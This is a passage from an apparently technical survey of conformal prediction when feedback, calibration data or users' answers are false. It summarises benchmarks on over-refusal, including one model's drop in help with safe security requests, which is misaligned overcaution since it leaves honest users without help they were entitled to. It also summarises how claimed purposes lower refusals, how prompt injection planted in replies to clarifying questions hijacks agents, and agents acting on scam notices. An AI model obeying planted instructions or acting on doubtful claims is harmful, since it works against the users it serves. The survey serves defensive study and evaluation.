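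*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) gets more information from this feedback. Its method chooses at random from a fixed list of thresholds and gradually shifts towards those that have done well. After a hit, the true answer shows how every threshold on the list would have done. After a miss at 0.80, every lower threshold would also have missed, but the result at 0.90 remains uncertain. The adversary may be adaptive.

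The coverage guarantee comes from the method's regret, which is the difference between its total loss and that of the best single threshold in hindsight. Ramalingam and colleagues show that small regret under the usual loss doesn't guarantee coverage against an adversary. Yang and colleagues use a different loss, which at α = 0.1 is 0.19 for a hit and 0.91 for a miss, apart from a small adjustment for set size. The threshold that includes every answer never misses, so its average loss is about 0.19. A method with small regret must have an average loss close to that or lower, so it can't miss often, because each miss adds 0.72 more loss than a hit.

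The same arithmetic shows that the adjustment for set size fades as the planned number of rounds grows, so over a very long run the loss favours never missing, even if that means large sets. The formal bound is also loose. With 200 thresholds and 50,000 rounds, one of its terms alone allows a miss rate more than 35 percentage points above the target.

The new method performed much better than that in tests. On ImageNet photographs with a scoring rule that changed over time, its miss rate approached the 15% target over 50,000 rounds, while the miss rate of an earlier method that assumes stable data drifted away from its target. MVP, which received every label, produced smaller sets than the new method. A second test used data on noise from aircraft wing sections, with inputs that shifted partway through. After the shift, the new method missed less often than its target but again returned larger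 sets than MVP. Neither test included an adversary who reacted to the sets.

### Choosing between a prediction and a label

Sometimes a system gets no feedback on its predictions. For example, a lightweight monitor that screens prompts to a language model may pass some of them to a human reviewer, and only those prompts get a reliable label. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In each round, the method either returns a prediction set or requests the true label, and it receives no feedback on whether the sets it returns contain the true label.

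The method queries in a randomly chosen fraction of the rounds, about T^(−1/3). In the other rounds, it draws a threshold from a list, favouring thresholds that would have done well on the queried cases. A threshold m, between 0 and 1, keeps every answer whose probability is within m of the most likely answer's. If the kept answers include the correct one, the reward is 1 − m(1 − β), where β is the operator's target coverage. The reward is zero if they don't, or if the method queries in that round.

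The set with every answer has m = 1 and earns β in every round, so the best fixed threshold earns at least β on average. The method's own average is lower by its regret per round, which is of order T^(−1/3). Since only hits earn anything, and none earns more than 1, the expected share of rounds with a hit is at least β − O(T^(−1/3)). For 32 thresholds and β = 0.9, the full formula gives:

| Rounds | Share of rounds with a query | Guaranteed expected coverage |
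|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 2.2% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 85% |

These figures count every query as a miss, so coverage among the sets the system returns can be higher. An operator who knows the number of rounds in advance can raise β to compensate.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on prompts that people might send to a language model. A small classifier had to label each prompt as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. They trained it only on plainly worded prompts, and its accuracy on such prompts was 78.5%. It fell to 59.1% on 6,404 prompts rewritten to get past safeguards. Coverage stayed above the guaranteed level on both kinds of prompt.

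With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, the sets for rewritten prompts averaged 3.0 of the 14 labels, and coverage was 72%, well above the guaranteed 48%. With eight thresholds, coverage was 78%, but the sets averaged 5.8 labels. ACI returned smaller sets at similar coverage. The difference was modest, given that ACI received every label and the new method received about one in twenty.

The guarantee assumes an oblivious adversary, who may know the classifier and the algorithm in full but can't react to the results. The rewritten prompts met this condition because they came from an existing collection. A user who rewords a prompt after seeing the result violates it. Skalse and colleagues leave adaptive adversaries to future work, so an operator facing persistent users can't rely on this bound.

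### When users report hits and misses falsely

A spammer with several mailboxes can mark spam as legitimate, so the filter counts a miss as a hit. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies how such reports affect long-run coverage. It analyses an update that moves the threshold directly, but the effect on ACI is the same.

Suppose users falsify a share ρ of all reports. ACI responds only to what they report. If every false report hides a miss, the earlier bound still applies to the reported misses, which number at most αT + 11 in the running example. The hidden misses add at most ρT, so

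number of true misses ≤ (α + ρ)T + 11.

False reports of misses can't raise this limit, because they increase the reported misses but not the true ones. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the true miss rate can reach about 15% while the operator records 10%.

Reporting hits as misses makes the sets larger instead. If users do this in 20% of rounds, the working level keeps falling even after every set contains every possible answer. A thousand such rounds can lower it from 0 to −1. After the attack stops, the level takes another thousand honest rounds to return to 0, and until then every set still contains every possible answer.

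The first of Wang and colleagues' two repairs prevents this by ignoring reports that can't be true. The operator already knows that a set with every answer contains the correct one and that an empty set doesn't. The working level then stays close to the range from 0 to 1, and the sets recover quickly. But the repair doesn't detect a user who hides misses when the set is neither empty nor full, so the true miss rate can still reach α + ρ.

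Their second repair estimates how often reports are wrong. In some rounds, the system returns every answer or none, which fixes the result in advance, so it can check the report against that result. Nine in ten of these test sets are full and one in ten is empty, which keeps their miss rate near 10%. The system then uses the estimated error rate to correct later reports. For example, if each report has a 10% chance of being wrong, the system counts a reported miss as 1.125 misses and a reported hit as −0.125, so that on average the total equals the true number of misses.

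Random errors in the reports can make the prediction sets far too large. With a 10% error rate, sets that never miss still produce a reported miss rate of 10%, so an uncorrected update settles only when the sets contain almost every label. In a test on CIFAR-100 with random errors and 10,000 rounds, the uncorrected update's coverage approached 100%, and its sets grew towards all 100 labels. Ignoring impossible reports reduced both coverage and set size. Correcting the remaining reports brought coverage close to the 90% target with much smaller sets, after only 50 test rounds.

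In a second experiment, long runs of true reports alternated with long runs of false ones. The system checked one report at regular intervals and assumed the following reports were true or false to match. Coverage stayed near the target when checks were frequent relative to the length of the runs, and rose above it when they were rare.

Neither experiment involved a user trying to defeat the correction. An empty or full set is easy to spot, so such a user could recognise the test rounds and report truthfully in them while hiding misses in the others. The system would then treat all reports as accurate. An operator who expects deliberate false reports should have someone other than the user check a random sample of ordinary rounds.

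### Users who supply calibration cases

Users can also influence a threshold that the operator computes once, if the calibration set includes their data. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. A user who can alter k of those cases does the most damage by replacing k high scores with low ones. The threshold then drops to the score that originally ranked (90 − k)th, and average coverage falls by k percentage points.

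The operator can repair this without knowing which cases the user altered. If the user altered k cases, at least 90 of the original scores must be at or below the (90 + k)-th smallest score now in the set, so using that score as the threshold restores the guarantee. This works for up to nine altered cases, but with ten the threshold is infinite.

Adding cases lowers coverage less than altering them does. If a user adds nine very easy cases to 90 genuine ones, the threshold is the 81st smallest genuine score, and coverage is 81/91, or 89%. Altering nine of 99 genuine cases would lower it to 81%. But a user can still make the sets useless by adding cases. If ten of the 99 cases have the highest possible score, the threshold equals that score and every set is trivial.

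Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) give tighter thresholds by accounting for how far each altered score could have moved. They search for the most cautious threshold consistent with at most k changes, so the guarantee holds even if the user studied the whole calibration set first. The table gives their results for false labels on CIFAR-10, with prediction set sizes for an unaltered calibration set.

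| False labels allowed for | Ordinary coverage under attack | Robust coverage under attack | Average robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

The paper reports calibration sets of 100 to 150 cases. With sets that large, the rank argument implies that one false label should cause a loss of at most one percentage point, not 2.5, so this test may have used fewer cases.

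The method tolerates many more changes if the labels are correct and users can only alter the images slightly. With a perturbation budget of 0.12, the robust sets averaged 1.84 labels when three calibration images could be altered and 3.17 when all of them could. With a budget of 0.25, they averaged 7.32 of the ten labels when all the images could be altered. A perturbation budget doesn't constrain false labels, so the operator has to limit their number, for example by capping how many calibration labels any one person can supply.

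## Clarifying questions and what false answers do to the guarantee

A user can also give false information within a single case, when the system asks a question to narrow a prediction set. The coverage guarantee applies to the set before the question. Whether the system then picks the right member depends on the user's answer.

### Asking when the set has several members

In the basic procedure, the system acts if its prediction set has one member. Otherwise, it shows the members to the user and asks which one is right. If none is right, the user halts the system.

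If the user answers truthfully, the system succeeds whenever the set contains the truth. A single member must then be right, and if there are several, the user picks the right one. The chance of success is therefore at least 1 − α.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure for robots that follow instructions in plain language. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and conformal prediction selects among the five. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to chatbots, where the options are intents, the things a customer might want done. If more than seven intents remain, the system asks the customer to rephrase the message or hands it to a person.

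| Task | Target | Success (robots) or coverage (chatbots) | Settled without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot | 85% | 87% | 33% |
| Food-sorting robot, several steps | 75% | 76% | 8% |
| Chatbot, flight information, 26 intents | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Chatbot, online banking, 77 intents | 97% | 98% | 73% |
| Chatbot, Dutch bank, 61 intents | 90% | 91% | 25% |

The robots' figures measure how often they chose the right plan. Without help, the kitchen robot chose correctly in 62% of trials and the sorting robot in 41%. With help, some correct plans still failed in execution, so the kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks and the sorting robot 74%.

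The chatbot figures come from labelled messages, and no customer answered the questions, which offered about three options on average. The coverage figures also exclude messages the system rejected as too ambiguous, which were 11% of messages at the Dutch bank. The conformal guarantee applies to all messages together, so if 10% of all sets miss the true label, the misses could make up just over 11% of accepted messages.

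*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the procedure to teams of robots. Each robot has its own prediction set, so the user can see which robot needs help.

A halt and a wrong action both count as failures in the guarantee, though a halt is usually much safer. Real people may not halt when the right option is missing. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) had 50 people estimate the number of shapes in a briefly shown picture, with help from an AI system's prediction sets. In one version, participants whose first guess included the right number dropped that number in 5% of trials when the system's sets also included it, and in 35% when they did not.

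### Choosing the next question

A system can also ask about something other than the options themselves. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses the question expected to leave the smallest prediction set. Suppose four animals remain, all equally likely, and two of them live in water. Asking whether the animal lives in water leaves two options whatever the answer. Asking whether it is a seal leaves one option a quarter of the time and three otherwise, for an average of 2.5, so the method would ask about water.

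Chan and colleagues tested this on Twenty Questions with 20 possible animals and a second language model giving the answers. With free-text answers, their method found the animal 83% of the time after an average of 10.6 questions. A method that measured uncertainty from the model's own probabilities found it 65% of the time after an average of 10.0 questions. With yes-or-no answers, their method found the animal only 37% of the time, compared with 57% for a method that plans several questions ahead.

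They also simulated medical interviews based on US licensing exams, with one language model as the doctor and another as the patient. The new method was more accurate than the probability-based one in internal medicine and paediatrics, and about as accurate in neurology. The researchers wrote the questions from facts already in each patient's record, so the simulated patient could always answer them, whereas real patients often can't.

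Chan and colleagues compute one threshold for each number of questions, and the coverage guarantee holds only on average over randomly sampled chains of questions. In use, the method selects its questions instead of sampling them at random, so coverage may be lower for the chain it asks. Coverage fell below some of the targets in Twenty Questions, and it also fell short in neurology, where there were only 36 calibration cases.

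### When the number of questions varies

Calibrating each round separately doesn't guarantee coverage for a system that decides when to stop asking questions. In an example with 100 cases and three rounds of questions, a different ten cases in each round get a one-member set with a wrong answer, while all the other sets have several members and contain the right answer. Coverage is 90% in every round. But a system that stops at the first one-member set stops at all 30 wrong ones, so it fails in 30% of cases.

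*From Debate to Decision* (2026) calibrates the answers of several language models after each round of a debate. It acknowledges that its guarantee holds for any round fixed in advance, but not for the first round that produces a one-member set.

One repair is to divide the permitted error among the rounds. If the three rounds have error rates of at most 2%, 3% and 5%, the chance that any of their sets misses the truth is at most 10%, so the system can stop after any round. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, also divide the error among rounds and search for the division that best balances accuracy against the number of rounds. In tests with up to three rounds, coverage was at or above the target in nearly every setting. Stopping early reduced the number of rounds by varying amounts, with one model averaging 2.6 rounds on one collection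 of questions and 1.8 on another. These systems gathered information by searching documents, so the tests don't show what happens when a user supplies it.

For robots that plan several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the worst score that each case's correct answers receive at any step. With probability at least 1 − α, every step's prediction set then contains the correct answer, so the guarantee holds wherever the process stops. The same idea works for clarifying questions if the operator first fixes the rule for choosing them, then runs it on fresh calibration cases up to the maximum number of rounds.

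*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates when a chatbot stops asking clarifying questions. The chatbot keeps asking until a language model rates the request as clear enough. The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability, the request is unambiguous when the chatbot answers. But a false reply can also make the request unambiguous, and the chatbot then meets this standard while answering the wrong request.

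### A bound on the damage

Ren and colleagues' proof assumes accurate human help, and they list this among the method's limitations. Suppose instead that, over all cases, the user gives at least one false answer with probability λ. We can compare two hypothetical runs of each case, one with the user's actual answers and one with true answers, keeping everything else the same.

The truthful run fails with probability at most α. The two runs are identical unless the user gives a false answer. The actual run can therefore fail only if the truthful run fails or the user gives a false answer, which gives

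success ≥ 1 − α − λ.

The argument doesn't require false answers to be independent of the system's own errors, and it works for any number of questions. Assuming independence would raise the bound only slightly, from 85% to 85.5% when α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05.

If a system asks one question in a share h of cases and a share r of the answers are false, then λ = h × r. The kitchen robot had a target of 85% and asked for help in 67% of trials. If 5% of the answers were false, λ would be about 3%, and the robot would choose correctly at least 82% of the time. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tests robots with a scripted answerer that is right 80% of the time. At that accuracy, the kitchen robot's guarantee would be about 72%. If 40% of the answers were false, the guarantee would be 58%, below the 62% success rate the robot achieved without help.

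Asking more questions increases the risk of a false answer. If each answer has an independent 2% chance of being false, λ is 2% for one question and 18% for ten. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) calibrates a limit on how often the robot asks for help, mainly to avoid overburdening people, but the limit also reduces this risk. With α = 0.1 and a limit of 30%, the success rate would be at least 60% even if every answer were false.

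That calculation assumes ordinary requests. A user can word every request so vaguely that the system always has to ask, and then answer falsely each time. λ is then 1, and the bound guarantees only that the probability of success is at least −α, which is always true. The bound is therefore useful only for mistakes and occasional lies, when the operator has evidence of how common they are.

### How a false answer does its damage

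The bound counts every case with a false answer as a failure. In practice, a false answer can cause a failure in three ways, and an operator has to test for each differently.

A false answer can eliminate the true option directly. If the set contains A and B, the truth is B, and the user picks A, the system discards B. Better scores would not help, because the set already contained the true option before the question. Questions that narrow the options quickly are especially vulnerable. When each answer halves the remaining options, one false answer always eliminates the true one, and later answers can't restore it.

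A false answer can also distort the scores in systems that rerun the model on the whole conversation instead of striking out options. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, set using conversations with truthful users. After an honest answer, the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.45, so its score is 0.55 and it stays in the set. After a false answer, the probability is 0.08 and the score is 0.92, so the diagnosis drops out even though the user never rejected it.

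Scores can shift in this way even if nobody lies. According to *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation in Digital Psychiatric Intake* (2026), developers usually model simulated patients as cooperative and truthful, although psychiatrists have long studied patients who conceal or exaggerate symptoms. Real patients may also give answers that are true but vague or incomplete. A threshold calibrated on clear, complete answers may then be too strict. The λ bound doesn't account for this loss, because it assumes that truthful answers look like those in the calibration set.

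Third, an early answer affects which questions come later. If a customer falsely tells a bank's chatbot that a problem concerns a loan, the chatbot may ask only about loans after that. The customer can answer all of those questions truthfully without the real problem coming up. Ren and colleagues' multi-step calibration has the same weakness, because it assumes that the robot took the correct action at every earlier step. After a wrong action, the robot faces situations unlike any in the calibration set.

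An operator can test for struck-out options by changing answers in stored conversations, and for distorted scores by rerunning the model on the changed text. Testing for steering requires new conversations, because the stored ones don't contain the questions that would have followed a false answer.

The user's answers affect what the system shows, which in turn affects what the user says next. Noorani and colleagues argue that this makes it infeasible to calibrate long exchanges in advance. They adjust the thresholds after each case, much as adaptive conformal inference does, so their long-run guarantee holds even when users lie, if someone reveals the true answer each time.

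Their method uses one threshold for answers the user proposes and another for answers the user leaves out. In one version of the shape-counting study, the system could miss the true answer in 5% of cases where the user had proposed it and in 50% where the user had not, with both percentages taken over all cases. If a user always leaves out the true answer, only the 50% limit applies. An operator who expects such users should set each limit at a level that would be acceptable on its own.

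### Questions about wants and questions about facts

How much a lie matters depends on whether the user decides what the correct answer is. The user does decide when a system asks what they want, but questions about identity, medical history or the purpose of a request have factual answers that the user can misstate.

Suppose a customer writes to a bank, "I need a new card." The prediction set contains "replace a lost card", "renew an expiring card" and "order a second card", so the chatbot asks which one the customer means. A customer who wants a renewal but picks "order a second card" will get a second card. A mistaken choice counts towards λ, though a confirmation message might catch it. A customer who lies on purpose gains nothing, because they could have asked for a second card at the start. An operator who defines the correct outcome as the customer's final choice doesn't need to worry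 about deliberate lies here.

Suppose an online pharmacy receives 1,000 requests for sildenafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction that can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure in people who take nitrates for chest pain. The possible outcomes are "supply" and "refer to a doctor", and α is 0.1. In 400 cases the prediction set contains both outcomes, so the system asks whether the patient takes nitrates. Of these 400 patients, 50 do, and the correct outcome for them is "refer to a doctor".

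If 20 of the 50 deny it and everyone else answers truthfully, λ is 2% and the system is guaranteed to be right at least 88% of the time. If all 50 deny it, λ is 5% and the guarantee is still 85%, even though the system has supplied a dangerous drug to every patient the question was meant to protect. The guarantee is an average over all patients, and it barely changes because few of them have a reason to lie. For those 50 patients alone, λ is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing.

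Withholding an answer has a different effect from giving a false one. *MedDialBench* (2026), a test of diagnosis by language models, distinguishes simulated patients who fabricate symptoms or deny findings from those who conceal facts or deflect questions. If the pharmacy's patients decline to answer and the system leaves both outcomes in the set, coverage doesn't fall. But if the model treats silence as a "no", withholding a "yes" has the same effect as lying.

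The answers to some clarifying questions depend on both what the user wants and the facts. Ren and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put a bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The user can decide which bowl they mean, but not whether metal is safe in a microwave. Similarly, a bank customer can decide which account to close, but only if they own it. In such cases, the operator should treat the user's choice as settling only what the user wants.

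### Letting answers add options but not remove them

The first set's guarantee holds however the user lies if unchecked answers can add options to the set but never remove them. The final set then contains everything in the first set, so it contains the truth whenever the first set did, no matter what the user says or how many questions the system asks. Coverage is still at least 1 − α, provided the user didn't also manipulate the original request. A system that rescores the options after each answer can meet this condition by keeping every option that was in any earlier set.

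The rule removes most of the benefit of asking clarifying questions. With truthful answers, the pharmacy's system could settle all 400 unclear requests on its own. Under the rule, none of their prediction sets can shrink, so a pharmacist has to review all 400 to protect the 50 patients who take nitrates. At the Dutch bank, where only a quarter of messages produced a one-member set, the system would have to hand off most of the others. A user who wants to cause delays can also add options until every set is trivial.

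Under the rule, an answer is most useful when the set has only one member, whereas the basic procedure asks a question only when the set has several. Suppose the pharmacy's first set for a patient contains only "supply", but the patient mentions taking nitrates when asked. The system can then add "refer to a doctor" and correct its mistake before acting on it. This relies on patients disclosing something that may stop them from getting the drug, so it catches oversights better than lies.

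An operator can limit the rule's drawbacks by applying it only to questions about facts and letting answers about what the user wants remove options as usual. An answer about a fact can also remove options if the operator checks it against a reliable record, such as the patient's prescriptions. The probability that the check misses a false answer then replaces λ in the bound.

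## Measured effects of clarification on language models

The bound in the previous section depends on how often users give false answers, but not on how far each false answer moves the system. Measuring that effect would require comparing the coverage of a system with a conformal guarantee when it receives false replies and when it receives truthful ones. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment. Skalse and colleagues let an adversary choose the cases, but the labels their system requests are always true. Hu and Su measured coverage under planted messages, but those came from supposed peers, not from a user answering a question.

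Several 2026 studies tested related behaviour in language models without prediction sets. They show how much a user's words can change a model's output, but not how much a lie would reduce coverage.

### Stating a harmless purpose

Someone who asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media may be a fraudster or a marketing student. If the model refuses and the user then claims to be a student, the model cannot check this. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) collected 398 queries that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, runs 5,970 simulated conversations with each of 14 models. In two thirds of the conversations, the user reveals the purpose at some point. In the rest, the user only objects, rephrases the request or makes small remarks such as "I see".

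The benchmark has a checklist for each query of about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose, and it measures useful content as the share of them that the model provides at any point in the conversation. Another language model rates the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, where 4 or more means prohibited content. A conversation gets the rating of its most harmful response.

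| Model | Useful content: first response | No purpose stated | Purpose stated | Harmfulness: first response | No purpose stated | Purpose stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 29% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 43% | 65% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 31% | 57% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 15% | 53% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

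Across all 14 models, useful content rose by 24 to 51 percentage points after the first response when the user stated a purpose, and by 5 to 20 points otherwise. Harmfulness rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points with a stated purpose and by 0.2 to 1.8 points without one, so much of the rise comes from simply continuing the conversation. Qwen3-Next had the largest rise in harmfulness, 2.4 points with a stated purpose, but it also rose by 1.8 points without one. Depending on the model, harmfulness rose by 0.4 to 1.3 points more when the user stated a purpose.

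Scoring each conversation by its worst response also makes the rise look larger than it is for a typical response. A conversation with one response rated 4 and five rated 1 scores 4, and a longer conversation has more chances to produce a bad response. Conversations with and without a stated purpose had the same mix of lengths, so length doesn't explain the gap between them. Averaged over models, the rating of a single response rose from 1.72 at the start to 2.56 with a stated purpose and 2.01 without.

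The averages don't show how much the models differed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.9% of first responses contained prohibited content, and 12.2% of conversations with a stated purpose contained it at some point. For Qwen3-Next, the figures were 9.4% and 65.0%. Each further message that revealed the purpose was associated with an increase of about 10 percentage points in useful content and 0.35 points in harmfulness.

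The simulated users in CarryOnBench were all honest, but a model receives only their messages, so a liar who sent the same ones would get the same responses. The benchmark therefore measures how much a stated purpose changes a model's responses. It doesn't measure how often liars succeed, because a response can break a usage policy without giving a criminal anything that works, and because a real liar could try several purposes and keep the most effective one, which the simulated users didn't do.

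Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, came closer to testing the effect of a lie. They put an unverified statement before computer-security requests, such as a claim that the user was doing coursework or testing a client's systems. They tried four such statements with five models on 50 tasks. Without a statement, GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of the risky requests. Adding one lowered this to between 20.8% and 50.6%, and the coursework claim lowered it most.

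Three of the other models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request in all conditions, but its rate of helping with safe ones fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, so honest users who explained themselves would have got less help. The statements came with the original request, so the results don't show how these models would treat the same statements in reply to a question they had asked.

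### Different versions of one request

A model that takes purpose into account should respond differently to the same task when the purpose changes. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, matched in subject, type of help and level of detail. They tested 20 models and counted a task as safe only if the model responded safely to all three versions.

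The share of tasks on which a model was safe on all three versions can't be higher than the average safety of its individual responses, and for every model it was lower. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was more often safe on all three versions of a task.

Models were also inconsistent when only the wording changed. Uppaal and colleagues wrote each ambiguous request in five ways. Averaged over models, all five responses were safe for 53% of tasks, all five were unsafe for 21%, and the rest were mixed. At least one wording therefore produced an unsafe response for about 47% of tasks. A malicious user could get that response by rewording the request a few times, without making any false claim.

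These percentages are approximate because a language model graded the responses. On ambiguous requests, its harm ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single human rater differed from the other raters' average by 0.56.

When models answered ambiguous requests with only general information, 58% of their responses were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When they turned the request into a safer task and helped with that instead, 19% were unsafe.

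No request in OpenSafeIntent misstates the user's purpose. The malicious versions reveal it, and the models respond once without asking questions. A liar would send the benign version, or an ambiguous one followed by a harmless explanation. The more a model's help depends on the stated purpose, the more a malicious user can gain by lying about it, so a good result on this benchmark doesn't show that a model resists lies.

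### Instructions planted in a reply

Someone other than the user can also exploit a clarifying question. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that use email, chat, travel and banking tools. In the attacks it tests, a third party hides an instruction in text the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection.

The benchmark has 728 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. In ordinary execution, the user describes the task in full and the agent encounters the planted instruction in data from a tool, such as an email. In the clarification condition, the task lacks one necessary detail, often a date or a recipient, so the agent has to ask for it. The reply supplies the correct detail along with the planted instruction. With clarification, the attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 34.0% for OpenAI's o3 and from 2.2% to 35.7% for Gemini-3-Flash.

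Two things differ between these conditions: the agent is waiting for information, and the attack arrives through the reply. To separate them, Sehwag and colleagues added a condition in which the agent had asked a question but met the attack in ordinary tool data. The change in success is then the sum of two differences:

- **Waiting state:** success through tool data after a question, minus success through tool data in ordinary execution.
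- **Reply channel:** success through the reply, minus success through tool data after a question.

| Model | Success in ordinary execution | Success through the reply | Effect of waiting (points) | Effect of reply channel (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.2% | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 4.9% | +0.2 | +4.7 |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% | −1.2 | +32.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% | +5.0 | +28.3 |
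| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 77.3% | −16.1 | +26.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% | −4.6 | +50.9 |

The two effects don't add up exactly to the difference between the success rates, because the rates for ordinary execution cover all 728 pairs, while each model's other figures cover only the pairs on which it asked a question (between 54% and 81% of the total). Replies were still the more effective route for every model on the 68 pairs where all ten models asked, so the choice of pairs doesn't explain that result.

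Waiting alone made some models slightly easier to attack and others harder. Most of the increase came from the reply channel, probably because the agent had asked for the text and expected to need it. The wording may also have contributed, because a language model wrote each malicious reply to fit the agent's question, which would make the planted instruction look more relevant than one in an unrelated email.

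The user may be honest in such an attack. They might copy the answer from a document the attacker has altered, or the agent might ask in a shared chat channel where anyone can reply. Because the reply still answers the question correctly, a prediction set could shrink to the right option while the agent also carries out the attacker's instruction. The agents in these tests often did both the user's task and the attacker's.

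ASPI shows that the λ in the bound 1 − α − λ has to include every reply someone has tampered with, even if its answer is true, because the tampering alone can make the system fail. An operator who estimates λ only from users' reasons to lie would miss these cases. ASPI doesn't measure how often a false answer misleads a model.

Sehwag and colleagues tested two defences on two Gemini models. A prompt guard scans messages and removes passages that look like planted instructions. A tool filter removes tools the task doesn't seem to need. The table shows how often attacks made through the reply succeeded, and how often the agent completed the user's task after an honest reply.

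| Defence | Gemini-3-Flash: attacks | Gemini-3-Flash: tasks | Gemini-3.1-Pro: attacks | Gemini-3.1-Pro: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 55.2% | 24.3% | 78.7% |
| Prompt guard | 27.0% | 24.7% | 12.3% | 43.0% |
| Tool filter | 23.9% | 49.2% | 19.3% | 68.8% |

The prompt guard halved attack success on Gemini-3.1-Pro, but also cut completion of honest tasks by almost half. The tool filter reduced completion less, but it can't block an attack that uses the same tools as the task. For instance, an attack that sends an email still works if the user's task involves sending one. Neither defence was tested against an attacker who had adapted to it, so real attackers might succeed more often than those in the tests.

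### Doubtful claims and wrong answers

A model can recognise that a claim is doubtful and still act on it. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested this with users who forward false notices to an AI agent. Adding typical signs of a scam to 395 notices lowered their average credibility rating by 0.96 points, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Among the altered notices with a credibility rating of 1 or 2, the agent still took the harmful action 64.6% of the time.

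The way users asked made more difference. In a separate comparison, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level when users told the agent to handle the notice appropriately instead of requesting the action directly. The agents asked no clarifying questions here, and the users were passing on someone else's lie. The results still suggest that operators should test what a system does after a false answer, as well as whether the model can tell that the answer is doubtful.

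Wrong answers to clarifying questions can also do damage during training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes training a model to ask useful questions by rewarding it according to a simulated user's replies. The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests when the simulator was capable but only 46% when it was weak, and its overall answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677 out of 1. The weak simulator's reply matched the user's real intention in only one of the eight ambiguous cases checked.

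The simulator was making mistakes, whereas a liar would choose which answers to falsify. But the training method accounts only for whether a question led to an unhelpful reply, not why. If an operator trains a system this way on real conversations, users who lie could cause it to ask all users fewer questions.

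## Limiting what a lying user can gain

An operator who can't stop users from lying can still limit what they gain by it, and this limit can hold even for a user who always lies. The bound 1 − α − λ guarantees nothing against such a user, and to use it the operator must estimate how often users give false answers.

### Measuring the gain

Each outcome of a case has some value to the user, and the user's answer script affects which outcome they get. The gain from lying is

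(highest expected value over all answer scripts) − (expected value of the truthful script).

The gain is never negative, because telling the truth is one of the scripts. In the online pharmacy example, 50 of the 400 patients asked about nitrates take them. Suppose getting sildenafil is worth 1 to each patient and a referral is worth 0. A patient on nitrates gets 0 by telling the truth and 1 by denying it, so the gain is 1. The other 350 get the drug by answering truthfully, so they gain nothing by lying. An operator who calculates the gain separately for each kind of patient can see who has a reason to lie, which an overall λ of 5% doesn't show.

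As with loan applicants, the result depends on what the operator assumes users want. A patient who forgets about a prescription also gives a false answer, but isn't trying to gain anything.

| What the operator does | Limit on the gain | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrates on every possible reply | A wrong decision in at most a share α of cases | The operator can list the replies or bound their effect |
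| Asks redundant questions | No gain | The user gives no more false answers than the questions allow for |
| Makes truthful answers pay | A small or predictable gain | The operator can act on the user's stated choice, or check facts |
| Asks for evidence | Only what withholding evidence can achieve | The user can't forge the evidence |

### Calibrating on every possible reply

Suppose a system asks a user three yes-or-no questions. The user can give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences of answers, even if later questions depend on earlier answers. If they do, the system could have seven different questions (one for the first round, two for the second and four for the third). A user could then script answers to all seven in 2⁷ = 128 ways, but each script produces one of the same eight sequences.

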